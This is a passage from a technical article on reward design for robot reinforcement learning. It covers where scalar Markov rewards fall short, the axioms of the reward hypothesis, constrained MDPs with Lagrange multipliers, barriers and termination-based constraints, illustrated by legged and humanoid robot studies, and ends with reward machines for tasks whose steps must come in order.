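The designer wants the medium policy, which is the fastest one within the limit. Suppose the reward is the number of parcels moved minus w times the number damaged. Each step up in speed, from slow to medium and from medium to fast, moves 80 more parcels and damages 0.4 more. The medium policy therefore scores higher than the slow one only if w is below 200, and higher than the fast one only if w is above 200, so no weight selects it. If the medium policy moved 900 parcels, any weight between 150 and 250 would select it,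 but the designer would have to find that range by experiment. A constrained MDP avoids this by stating the limit separately from the reward.

A single reward number also fails to express strict priorities, for a related reason. A hospital delivery robot might have to put avoiding collisions with people ahead of saving time, so that no amount of time saved justifies any extra risk. If the reward function penalizes a collision as much as a million seconds of delay, a shortcut that saves ten seconds still raises the expected reward when it adds less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never removes it.

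Even when a single reward cannot reproduce the whole ranking of policies, it can often select the right best policy. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in collision risk between them. If that difference is one in a million and no policy can save more than 600 seconds, any collision penalty above 600 million seconds selects the same best policy as a strict priority on avoiding collisions. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, also accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But a real hospital corridor has no smallest difference in risk, and a penalty that large would teach an untrained robot to stay parked.

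Also, few designers are likely to want a strict priority. If every movement carries some small risk of hitting someone, a robot that puts safety first will never leave its dock. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such objectives suit only cases where nothing can be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice. A hospital would probably settle for a very low risk threshold instead.

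Designers also often want a robot to avoid risk. Suppose a robot has one battery charge to unload a truck. A slow grip reliably moves 5 boxes, while a fast grip moves 11 half the time and jams before moving any the other half (the numbers are from Skalse and Abate). At one point per box, the fast grip has the higher average score, 5.5 to 5. A cautious designer might instead score each run by the square root of the number of boxes moved, which gives an average of 2.24 for the slow grip and 1.66 for the fast one. But then the first box is worth 1 point, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. The reward for a box depends on how many the robot has already moved, so it is not Markov unless the state includes a count.

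Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. Therefore, no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root or logarithm of another Markov reward's return, or to any of the other curves that economists use for risk aversion. The proof includes trajectories that may be impossible in a particular environment. A suitable reward can exist where each state can be reached in only one way, because the state then identifies the history.

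Finally, some tasks concern what the robot could do. An inspection robot might have to remain able to drive back to its charger at all times, whether or not it ever goes back. If the engineer knows the building, a reward can easily express this by penalising the robot for entering any room with no way out. Suppose a second building has the same floor plan, but one door locks behind the robot. Going through that door is harmless in the first building but breaks the rule in the second. A Markov reward gives the same number in both, because the state, action and next state are the same. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward can express any task of this kind in any one known environment, but that no single reward works in all environments, except where the ability makes no real difference to the ranking of policies.

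Skalse and Abate argue that writing a new reward for every environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work where the environment is unknown. This objection is weaker in robotics than in theory, since most robots train in a simulator whose rules the engineer can inspect. It matters again once the robot leaves the simulator and encounters a door that behaves differently from the simulated one. Skalse and Abate also sketch an alternative, which they have not tested, in which the robot learns a second value function for getting back to the start and earns nothing for entering states where that value is zero.

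### Turning a known policy into a reward

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that a reward only needs to make the right policy the best one. Such a reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. The designer gives 0 for the action the policy would take in each state and −1 for every other action. Skalse and Abate concede this and say it makes the question "rather trivial".

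The reply resolves several counterexamples. An engineer who doesn't mind which way the robot goes round the block can choose clockwise and reward only that. This works until something blocks the clockwise route, because the robot then has no incentive to try the other one.

But it is nearly useless for designing rewards, because the engineer would have to know the right action in every state, which would leave the robot little to learn. Such a reward also ranks imperfect policies badly. Suppose a pouring robot makes 150 movements. One policy deviates slightly from the prescribed movement at every step, gets all the liquid into the mug and scores −150. Another copies the first 140 movements exactly, then pours the liquid on the floor and scores −10.

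The reply does not extend to policies that need to be random. A security robot that takes the same route every night is easy to avoid, so its owner may want it to choose among three routes with equal probability. By the mixing argument, if that policy is optimal, then taking any one of the routes every night is also optimal. Many learning algorithms avoid this problem by adding a bonus for randomness to the return. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives axioms under which such a bonus is rational. They apply one of the usual requirements of rational choice to chance in the environment but not to the robot's own randomness. Because the bonus is added to the standard objective, this does not show that an ordinary reward is enough.

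### The exact conditions

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They start from the designer's preferences between histories, which are records of everything observed and done, and between gambles on histories, since a policy rarely guarantees a particular outcome. They assume that the designer prefers one policy to another if, from some point in time onwards, its gamble on histories is always the better one. A Markov reward then matches the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

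- Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences never go round in a circle.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues call the fifth axiom temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by some factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. An earlier step can weaken a preference about what follows, but it cannot reverse it. When all five axioms hold, the value u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is

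u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

This is the ordinary discounted sum, except that the discount may vary from step to step. A later revision by Bowling and colleagues comes with a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

The axioms distinguish problems that otherwise look alike. The packing task violates temporal γ-indifference because the better choice of second part depends on the first. A blue part is the better choice after a red one but the worse choice after a blue one.

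The warehouse limit violates independence. The designer prefers the slow policy to the fast one because the fast one damages too many parcels. Suppose a coin flip each shift decides whether the robot uses one of these policies or a very gentle one that averages 0.1 damaged parcels. Mixing the fast policy with the gentle one gives an average of 0.7 damaged parcels, which is within the limit. This mixture also moves more parcels than a mixture of the slow and gentle policies, so the designer now prefers the option that includes the fast policy. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained MDPs in general.

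The hospital robot's strict priority violates continuity, since no gamble that includes a collision, however unlikely, is as good as a slow but safe delivery. In 2025, Shakerinava and colleagues described such priorities with a "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe alternative. They showed that this axiom, together with the other usual ones, requires replacing the single reward with a score made of two numbers. The first is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, and the second is the ordinary expected return, which counts only when two policies tie on the first. The best policy can still be deterministic and work from every starting state, neither of which is guaranteed in a constrained MDP.

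*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the hypothesis as "axiomatically settled". That is fair if it means that the conditions are known, but a particular designer's goals may not satisfy them. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) consider the choice of axioms still open. They compare ways to state a goal and find that constrained, strictly prioritised, risk-sensitive and temporal-logic goals can all express things that a Markov reward cannot.

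### Choosing the state as well as the reward

Abel and colleagues take the states and actions as given. Robot engineers usually choose the state themselves, which removes many of the counterexamples. If the packing robot's state includes the colour of the first part, the engineer can give 1 point for a second part of the other colour. If the state of the robot on the tiled floor includes its last direction, the engineer can penalise every turn. Adding the direction roughly quadruples the number of states, which is a modest increase.

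Bowling and colleagues show that for every task that breaks only the fifth axiom, a suitable reward exists as long as it may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the value of the history so far. But a robot that makes 20 moves with four options each has about a trillion possible histories, so it would almost never see the same one twice. Abel and colleagues restricted themselves to Markov rewards partly for this reason.

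The engineer needs a short summary of the history that is sufficient for the task, such as the colour of one part or the number of boxes moved. Researchers have recently begun to treat such summaries formally. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running total, called a stock, to the state. Abel and Ho point out that this addition can express goals such as keeping a total within a given range. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets out axioms for preferences that depend on the past. One axiom requires that if two plans begin with the same step, and the first plan is at least as good as the second whatever state comes next, then the first is also at least as good now. For tasks made up of ordered steps, a reward machine supplies the summary of the history.

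The robot's policy also has to receive the extra information. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the learner does, and this can easily happen by accident in a simulator, where the reward code has access to everything. If only the reward code tracks the first part's colour, the packing robot gets 1 point for a blue part one time and nothing the next, and its inputs don't explain the difference. On a real robot, someone also has to build a sensor or detector for each new variable.

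A larger state can even help the inspection robot. If a route planner keeps checking whether the charger is still reachable and adds the result to the state, one reward can penalise losing the way back in any building. The planner, rather than the reward, then has to account for the locked door, which requires information about the lock.

None of this guarantees that the engineer will write the right reward. Most of Booth's participants wrote a wrong one for a task that a very simple reward could express. Bowling's axioms guarantee that a break-even probability exists between, say, a late delivery and a dropped one, but the engineer still has to decide what it is. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) starts from the fact that a reward and a discount factor together imply a ranking of trajectories, and proposes a metric for how well a reward is aligned. This helps in practice because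 an engineer who can't assign a number to a dropped parcel may still be able to pick the better of two runs.

A larger state does not help with the warehouse limit, because the limit applies to the average over many shifts, not to each shift. The engineer could set a limit for each shift, such as two damaged parcels, and add a damage counter to the state so that the reward can penalise a third. But that is a different requirement, and a penalty still does not guarantee that the robot will meet it.

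## Limits the robot must keep, as opposed to penalties it can trade away

Suppose a pouring robot could learn either of two policies. The fast one earns 10 points per attempt for speed but spills 5 percent of the time. The careful one earns 8 points and spills 0.1 percent of the time. The designer wants the robot to spill at most 1 percent of the time, so only the careful policy is acceptable.

If the reward function deducts P points per spill, the fast policy earns 10 − 0.05P on average and the careful one earns 8 − 0.001P. The careful policy scores higher only if P is more than 2/0.049, or about 41. Suppose an engineer sets P to 50, and a colleague later doubles the reward for speed. The two policies now earn 20 and 16 points before penalties, so P must exceed about 82 for the careful policy to score higher. With P still at 50, the robot goes back to spilling one pour in twenty. Limiting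 spills to 1 percent of pours rules out the fast policy before and after the change.

The right penalty also depends on what other policies the robot might find. Under the original speed reward and a penalty of 50, a policy that earned 9.5 points and spilled 2 percent of the time would score 8.5, beating the careful policy's 7.95 despite breaking the limit. The penalty would have to be above about 79 for the careful policy to score higher. An engineer can't do this calculation in advance, because nobody knows which policies the robot will find during training.

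### Constrained MDPs and their multipliers

In a constrained MDP, the designer states the limit directly. The robot has one or more costs as well as a reward, and it has to find the policy with the highest expected return J(π) among those that keep every cost within its limit:

maximise J(π) subject to C₁(π) ≤ d₁, …, Cₘ(π) ≤ dₘ

Each C is the expected total or average of a cost the designer can measure. If the cost is 1 for an attempt with a spill and 0 otherwise, C is the spill rate and the limit d is 0.01.

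Weighted sums cannot reproduce every threshold of this kind, but standard learning algorithms still need one number to maximise. Most methods therefore turn the constraints back into penalties and change the size of the penalties during training. The combined objective is called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ₁(C₁(π) − d₁) − … − λₘ(Cₘ(π) − dₘ)

The weights λ are called Lagrange multipliers, and they are never negative. As long as they stay fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which λ plays the part of the penalty P. The training procedure then adjusts them in a loop:

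1. Run the current policy for a batch of attempts and measure the average cost C.
2. Subtract the limit d. The result is positive if the policy breaks the limit.
3. Multiply the result by a step size η and add it to λ. If λ would become negative, set it to zero.
4. Train the policy with the new λ as the penalty, and go back to the first step.

As a formula, the update is λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

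Suppose the robot again chooses between the fast and careful policies, with η = 100, and training always finds the better of the two. The multiplier λ starts at zero, so the robot learns the fast policy. That policy spills 4 percentage points more than the limit allows, so each update adds 4 to λ. After eleven updates λ is 44, and the robot switches to the careful policy, which is 0.9 points under the limit. Each update now subtracts 0.9. After four more updates λ is down to 40.4, and the robot switches back.

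If someone doubles the speed reward, λ has to pass 82 instead of 41, which takes 21 updates instead of 11, but nobody has to choose the new value. A final λ of 41 means that tightening the limit by one percentage point would lower the reward by about 0.41 points per attempt.

In this example, the robot never stops switching between policies. In the long run it uses the fast policy about 18 percent of the time, which gives an average spill rate of exactly 1 percent and an average score of 8.37. This is the highest average score possible under a limit on the average spill rate. A designer who wanted the robot to be careful on every pour would need a different limit.

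### When no fixed penalty gives the right policy

No fixed penalty would make the robot prefer this mixture to both of the policies in it. At a penalty of exactly 2/0.049, the two policies and every mixture of them score the same. At any other penalty, one of the two policies scores higher than every mixture.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same difficulty with a robot that has to monitor two regions. The robot moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀.

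The solution is to toss a coin at every step between the two available moves, which gives each place exactly a third of the robot's time. Now suppose an engineer tries to get this behaviour from a weighted reward that pays 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂:

- If both weights are below 1, the robot does best by returning to R₀ whenever it can. It spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the other two.
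- If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the robot goes to R₁ and stays there forever. If λ₂ is the larger, it stays in R₂.
- If both weights are exactly 1, every place pays the same, so every policy is optimal.

The last case includes the right policy only because it includes every policy, so the reward gives the robot nothing to learn from. Adjusting the multipliers during training does not solve this, because at each moment they are still just weights. The policy keeps switching between extremes, so an engineer who stops training at any point gets one of them.

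The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* traces the problem with replacing limits by penalties to randomness. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained MDP may not. If the only good policies choose some actions at random, then even with the best possible multipliers on the penalties, the right policy scores the same as others that break the limits.

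Another of the post's examples shows that the best policy can depend on where the robot tends to start. Suppose a robot looks only one step ahead. Moving from the left state to the right one earns 1 point but uses up 1 unit of a safety allowance. Starting in the right state earns 1 point and adds 1 unit, and staying on the left changes neither the score nor the allowance. The allowance must not be negative on average. If the robot starts on the left 75 percent of the time, it should move right with probability 1/3. If it starts there 60 percent of the time, the probability rises to 2/3. The left state is the same in both cases, but the robot can take more risks there when more safe starts offset them. That may be acceptable for a limit on energy use, but it is a strange way to apply a limit meant to protect people in a crowded corridor.

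According to the post, randomised decisions are hard to justify in applications such as autonomous driving, where someone has to account for what the machine did. But requiring deterministic policies makes it NP-hard even to check whether any policy satisfies the constraints. With randomised policies, the same check can be done with a linear program.

To fix this, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multipliers to the state. During training, the robot practises with many values of λ and learns the best response to each. Once deployed, it starts with λ at zero and keeps updating it from what it has just done. In the monitoring problem, each multiplier records how far the robot has fallen behind its quota for a region. When the shortfall in R₁ grows large enough, the robot goes there and stays until it has caught up.

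Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that a robot running this procedure satisfies every constraint in the long run with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The proof mainly assumes that some policy satisfies all the constraints with some margin and that the measured costs are unbiased. They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions of a square. The robot met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

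Most engineers instead copy one finished policy onto the robot without the multipliers. This is sound when only one policy is best under the final multipliers. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect policies to tie for best in many problems, but their evidence is theoretical apart from two small simulations. The robot studies that follow all use a single finished policy, and in those that checked the policy against its limits, it mostly stayed within them.

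### A task made only of constraints

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the reward altogether. Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels on the ends. The task was to stand up from a random starting pose without damaging itself, which they described with five kinds of constraint:

- At the last time step, each of the six hip angles is within 0.001 radians of its target, and each of the six knee extensions is within a millimetre.
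- The robot never falls over.
- Its body never touches the floor.
- No hip turns faster than 2 radians per second.
- At the last time step, the body is level to within about 0.6 degrees.

Earlier work on getting up from a fall penalised the robot's pose at every step. Ishihara and colleagues constrain only the final pose, because the robot's pose on the way up doesn't matter. With the reward set to zero, the Lagrangian is a weighted sum of the constraint terms, which is the same form as a hand-written reward except that the training procedure adjusts the weights.

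For comparison, they wrote five ordinary rewards. All five deducted a point for falling, but each scored closeness to the upright pose differently. One scored it only at the end, one deducted a small amount at every step, one rewarded each improvement, and two rewarded closeness at every step along different curves. None got the robot to the target pose, though the one that rewarded improvements came closest. The constraint version reached it, using only the constraints on final pose and falling to keep the comparison fair.

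Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that some other reward might still work. Another reason for caution is that the constraint version differs from the five rewards in more than its adjustable weights. It measures the error of each joint separately, while the rewards combine all the joint positions and velocities into one number, and none of them simply deducts the final error of each joint. The comparison did not include a fixed-weight reward built from the same terms as the constraints, which would have shown how much the multipliers contributed.

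Adding one constraint at a time shows more clearly what each limit does. With only the pose and falling constraints, the hips reached 3.0 radians per second on average across ten runs. Forbidding contact between the body and the floor raised hip speed to 8.9, perhaps because the robot kept clear of the floor by swinging its legs. Adding the speed limit lowered it to 1.1. With all five constraints, hip speed was 1.7 and the body finished within 0.06 degrees of level, compared with about 4 to 7 degrees in the earlier tests. The body still touched the floor 0.6 percent of the time, although the limit was zero.

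The real robot stood up from all 19 poses the team tried, nine of them harder than the poses used in simulation. Ishihara and colleagues note that their approach suits tasks with a definite end point. A task such as "walk as fast as possible" has no natural threshold, so it still needs a reward.

### Three rewards and eleven constraints

In most tasks, a robot must maximise something while staying within limits. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) at KAIST trained robots to walk over rough ground without cameras. They used only three reward terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly, and handled all the other requirements with eleven constraints.

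Six of the constraints limit how often something happens. They cover joint angles, joint speeds, torques, contact between the ground and anything but the feet, the height and tilt of the body, and the timing of footsteps. The other five limit an average, such as how fast a foot slides while it is on the ground. The limit is 0.025 for most of the first six. For torque, this means at most 2.5 percent of the joints, on average, may be over their limit at any moment. Kim and colleagues would have preferred a limit of zero, but they found zero too hard to satisfy with a policy that acts partly at random.

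Instead of multipliers, they used a logarithmic barrier. The robot maximises

J(π) + (1/t) Σ log(dₖ − Cₖ(π))

where t is a fixed number, 100 in their experiments. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a cost approaches its limit. When the margin dₖ − Cₖ is 1, a small increase in cost loses the robot 0.01 points per unit. When the margin is 0.01, it loses 1 point per unit. A constraint that the robot satisfies comfortably therefore has almost no effect, and one that it is about to break has a strong effect.

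A logarithmic barrier works only while the policy is within its limits, because past a limit the remaining margin is negative and has no logarithm. An untrained policy breaks many limits at once, so Kim and colleagues give each broken constraint a temporary limit slightly above its current level. As the policy improves, the temporary limit comes down until it reaches the real one.

Six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kg, learned to walk in simulation, and all seven satisfied every constraint. Only the reward weight for torque needed adjusting by hand from robot to robot. Some limits, such as how high a robot had to lift its feet, also changed with its size. Two of the robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, then walked outdoors. In about 25 minutes of recordings from Raibo, an average of 0.7 percent of joints were outside their angle limits, 0.1 percent outside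 their speed limits and 0.2 percent outside their torque limits.

For comparison, the team carefully tuned a reward with twelve terms for Raibo. They then trained Anymal C, a robot that weighs twice as much, using the settings each method had used for Raibo. With the twelve-term reward, Anymal C followed commands much worse than Raibo had and held its legs far from the intended posture. The reward's penalty for bad posture had been large enough to matter on Raibo but was too small on Anymal C. With the constraints, Anymal C walked about as well as Raibo.

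On Raibo itself, the twelve-term reward had a lower velocity error than Kim and colleagues' constrained method, 0.359 compared with 0.498. They attribute the difference to the shape of their velocity reward. With the twelve-term reward's shape, their error fell to 0.367 on Raibo but was 0.547 on Anymal C. The constraints seem to have preserved walking style across robots better than accuracy.

They also compared the engineering work itself on a simpler task. A robot had learned to move forward, but it bumped its body on the ground, slid its feet and did not trot. The table shows nine rounds of fixing this with reward weights:

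| Round | New weight | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait mismatch | Score for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 1 | contact 1 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| 2 | contact 100 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 3 | contact 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 4 | slip 1 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 5 | slip 100 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 6 | slip 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
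| 7 | slip 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 8 | gait 100 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 9 | gait 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

With constraints, the same job took three rounds, one for each problem. The engineer set limits of 0.025 for body contact, 0.1 m/s for foot slip and 0.025 for gait mismatch. The final robot had no body contact, a foot slip of 0.09 m/s, a gait mismatch of 0.024 and a speed score of 0.92.

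This is one scripted case from the method's developers, and an engineer with better guesses would have needed fewer than nine rounds. Still, the table shows why weights are awkward to set. The useful weights ranged from 1,000 to 10,000, and nothing about the task suggests those values, whereas an engineer can choose a limit of 0.1 m/s by considering how fast the feet may slip. Fixing the gait in the last two rounds also made the slipping worse.

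Constraints do not reduce the number of things a designer must specify. Kim and colleagues replaced twelve terms with three rewards and eleven constraints, and they chose two of the limits by looking at training logs. The barrier also has settings to choose, including t. With t at 1,000 instead of 100, the policy broke the limit on unwanted body motion, and with t at 10 it stayed so far inside the limits that it followed commands poorly.

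### Breaking a limit can end the attempt

A method called constraints as terminations discourages a robot from breaking its limits by giving each violation some probability of ending the attempt. If the attempt ends, the robot loses all the reward it would have earned later. The further the robot exceeds a limit, the higher the probability. Training can do this without stopping the simulation by multiplying all later rewards by the probability that the attempt would have continued.

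If a robot expects to earn another 100 points and a violation has a 25 percent chance of ending the attempt, the robot loses 25 points on average by committing it. Doubling the reward doubles that loss to 50, so the penalty scales with the reward, unlike the fixed P in the pouring example. The robot can still break a limit when it expects to gain more than it loses. The method also works only if the robot expects to gain points over the rest of the attempt. If it expects to lose points, it benefits from breaking a limit because the attempt might end sooner.

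Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, used this method on Bolt, a small two-legged robot with no arms and feet that each touch the ground at a single point. The reward has just two terms, one for following the commanded velocity and one for following the commanded turning rate, and neither is ever negative. Constraints protect the hardware from collisions, hard footfalls and excessive torque, and keep the hips, knees and body within a range of angles.

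A constraint also sets the gait. Walking requires exactly one foot on the ground at any time, while jumping requires zero or two. To change from walking to jumping, Roux and colleagues replace that constraint and retrain the policy. Writing a reward for jumping would probably take more thought, since the engineer would have to decide how to weigh correct footfalls against following the command.

The policy walked on the real Bolt robot without further training, but the constraints alone did not make this possible. When the simulation left out joint friction, the real robot collapsed as soon as it started.

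### Energy and smoothness on humanoids

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) constrained the energy use of BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall. They turned only two requirements into constraints and left the other twelve terms in the reward. The first constraint limits the motors to 60 joules in 24 seconds, an average of 2.5 watts, at a walking speed of 0.1 m/s. The second requires the gait to be nearly symmetrical, so that a mirror image of the robot's situation leads to a mirror image of its action.

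The team first tried to save energy with an ordinary penalty, testing nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Small weights saved little energy, and large ones made the robot fall. With multipliers, training settled at the 60-joule limit and the robot stayed upright. On the real robot, the constrained policy used an average of 1.7 watts, compared with 3.9 for the policy with the energy penalty and 9.1 for a conventional controller that plans its steps from a model. Each average covers ten 10-second runs, from tests the team selected so that speeds were similar. Power use varied a lot, but the gap between the constrained policy and the conventional controller is large.

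Huang and colleagues chose the 60-joule limit by trial and error. They trained policies with limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules, each taking about four hours, and kept the one with the best compromise between energy use and stability. An engineer who knows the battery's capacity could set such a limit directly, but one who only wants "as little energy as possible" has to search for it, as with a penalty weight. Searching for a limit is easier because joules have a physical meaning and because the energy used by an unconstrained policy, about 100 joules, gives a starting point.

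Huang and colleagues also tried to turn three more requirements from reward terms into constraints: foot clearance, foot sliding and collisions between parts of the body. With five constraints the robot fell much sooner, and none of the three algorithms they tried satisfied the limit on self-collision. They suggest that humanoids have less room for error than four-legged robots because they balance on a smaller area, but Kim and colleagues' simulated Atlas, which also walks on two legs, satisfied eleven constraints. The training method may partly explain the different results. Kim and colleagues rescaled the learning signal from each cost to a common size, and Huang and colleagues name differences in scale as a likely cause of their trouble.

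*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) sets different limits for different parts of the body. A walking humanoid's legs have to react quickly to uneven ground, while its arms and head should stay steady enough to carry things and hold a camera. On a Unitree G1 robot, the leg joints could accelerate at up to 600 rad/s² and the arm joints at up to 20 rad/s². The method is a form of constraints as terminations in which the risk of termination begins at 70 percent of the limit, so the robot gets a training signal before it exceeds the limit.

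On the real robot, the constrained policy reduced the average acceleration of the arm joints to 1.75 rad/s², from 3.8 rad/s² under a baseline policy trained with a well-tuned smoothness reward. The legs improved only slightly. With a 1.2 kg weight in one hand, the constrained policy completed every run without help, while an operator had to step in to steady the robot under the baseline policy.

Much of the gain in simulation came from setting separate limits for the arms and legs. When constraints as terminations applied the loose leg limits to the whole body, the arm action rate, which measures how abruptly the commands change, was 1.63. Separate limits lowered it to 0.83 without the early warning and 0.65 with it. The smoothness reward scored 1.72, but it applied the same weights to the whole body. The comparison does not include a reward with a heavier smoothness penalty on the arms,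 which might have closed some of the gap.

The policy trained with the smoothness reward also came close to keeping within the limits, though they were not part of its reward. In simulation it exceeded the limit on arm action rate in 0.18 percent of time steps, compared with 0.12 percent for the constrained policy, and both followed the commanded speed equally well. A stricter setting cut the constrained policy's violations to 0.03 percent but raised its speed error from 0.30 to 0.35 m/s. Panchal and colleagues chose their limits from joint measurements of a policy that could already walk, so an engineer needs a reasonable reward before the constraints can improve on it.

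These studies disagree about which training method is best. Kim and colleagues chose a barrier because multipliers often make training unstable. Huang and colleagues found multipliers the most stable of four methods, while their version of the barrier either missed the energy limit or made the robot too cautious. PPO-Lagrangian, a common algorithm that uses multipliers, worked best for BRUCE but failed to learn Tachyon 3's task, where the most important constraints apply only at the last time step. In all four comparisons, the best-performing method was one the researchers had developed or chosen for their own robot. Constraints spare engineers some tuning of weights, but choosing and adjusting the algorithm offsets some of that saving.

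### Fifteen minutes and fewer than ten reward terms

Designers can also reduce reward engineering without using constraints. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) at Amazon trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, with an ordinary weighted sum of reward terms. Humanoid rewards often have more than twenty terms, but theirs has fewer than ten, including ones for following the commanded velocity, lifting the feet, keeping the torso upright and not falling. Nearly the same reward worked for both robots and for three learning algorithms. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card, in simulations with rough ground and repeated pushes, and the policies then worked on the real robots.

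The speed comes from simulating thousands of robots at once and from algorithms that reuse old experience across updates. It weakens the case for replacing weights with constraints to save labour. Kim and colleagues' training took about 32 hours per robot. If constraints save six rounds of tuning, as in their simpler example, they save eight days of computing at 32 hours a round but only an hour and a half at 15 minutes a round.

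Faster training doesn't help with a requirement that no set of weights can express, such as the monitoring quotas, or reveal a fault that nobody is measuring. Seo and colleagues' learning curves for walking measure how well the robots followed the commanded velocity, not their energy use or torque, where Huang and colleagues found the tuned penalty inadequate.

The recipe also keeps several limits outside the weighted sum. An attempt ends as soon as any part of the robot other than its feet, such as the torso, touches the ground. This is the simplest form of constraints as terminations, in which a violation ends the attempt with probability one. The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up for longer. Like multipliers, they change automatically during training, but they depend on how long the attempts last, not on how far the robot exceeds a limit.

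Seo and colleagues also limit the policy's actions, which are target positions for the joints. They base each joint's allowed range on the distance between its resting position and its mechanical limit. They introduced these bounds to stabilise learning and later found that training also worked without them once everything else was in place, but they kept them because they expect them to help with other robots. Bounds that are too tight can leave the robot without enough force, because the motors push harder the further the target is from the joint's current position.

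Unlike the penalties, multipliers and barriers, a bound on the robot's actions needs no learning, so even an untrained policy that moves at random stays within it. When a multiplier starts at zero, training does not discourage the policy from breaking a limit until the policy has already broken it. Kim and colleagues accept such violations because their robots train in simulation.

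## Steps that must come in order

A Markov reward depends only on what the robot is doing right now, which is enough to check a torque limit but not whether the robot did things in the right order. Checking the order also takes a record of what the robot did earlier.

Suppose a laboratory robot measures the acidity of samples with a probe. It has to rinse the probe, dip it in the sample and put it back in its holder. If it skips the rinse, residue from the last sample contaminates the new one. The robot observes only the positions of its joints, and between steps it always lifts the probe to the same position.

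Two different histories can end in the same observed state. The robot may have rinsed the probe and then lifted it, or lifted it straight out of the holder. The designer wants dipping the probe to earn a reward only after a rinse. A Markov reward can't make this distinction, because it depends only on the state, the action and the next state, which are the same in both cases.

Rewarding each step separately does not enforce the order. If the robot gets 1 point for entering the rinse and 1 for entering the sample, it gets both points whichever it enters first, apart from a small difference due to discounting. It can also earn more by going in and out of the rinse repeatedly, and a larger reward for rinsing would strengthen that incentive.

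The policy has the same problem as the reward. In the raised position, the robot has to move towards either the rinse or the sample, but its joint positions don't show which should come next.

As with the packing task, the solution is to add the missing history to the state. In this case, the history is a record of the completed steps, which a reward machine keeps.

### How a reward machine works

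Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a reward machine as a type of finite-state machine. It is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. The simple version has four parts:

- a finite set of states U, one of which, u₀, is the starting state
- a set of final states F, which end the attempt
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the machine's next state from its current state u and the set σ of facts that are true at the moment
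- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the reward for that transition

The facts come from a labelling function L(s, a, s′), which turns the robot's raw state, action and next state into true-or-false facts such as "probe in rinse". In the general version of the machine, each of its states supplies a reward function instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on details such as the distance to the sample.

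A reward machine for the probe task needs three working states and two final ones:

| Machine state | Fact detected | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrinsed (start) | probe in rinse | Rinsed | 0 |
| Unrinsed (start) | probe in sample | Spoiled (end) | 0 |
| Rinsed | probe in sample | Measured | 0 |
| Measured | probe in holder | Finished (end) | 1 |

After each movement, the labelling function lists the facts that are now true, the machine changes state if one of its rules applies, and the robot receives the reward. If no rule applies, the machine stays in the same state and the reward is zero. The policy's next input is the current state of both the robot and the machine.

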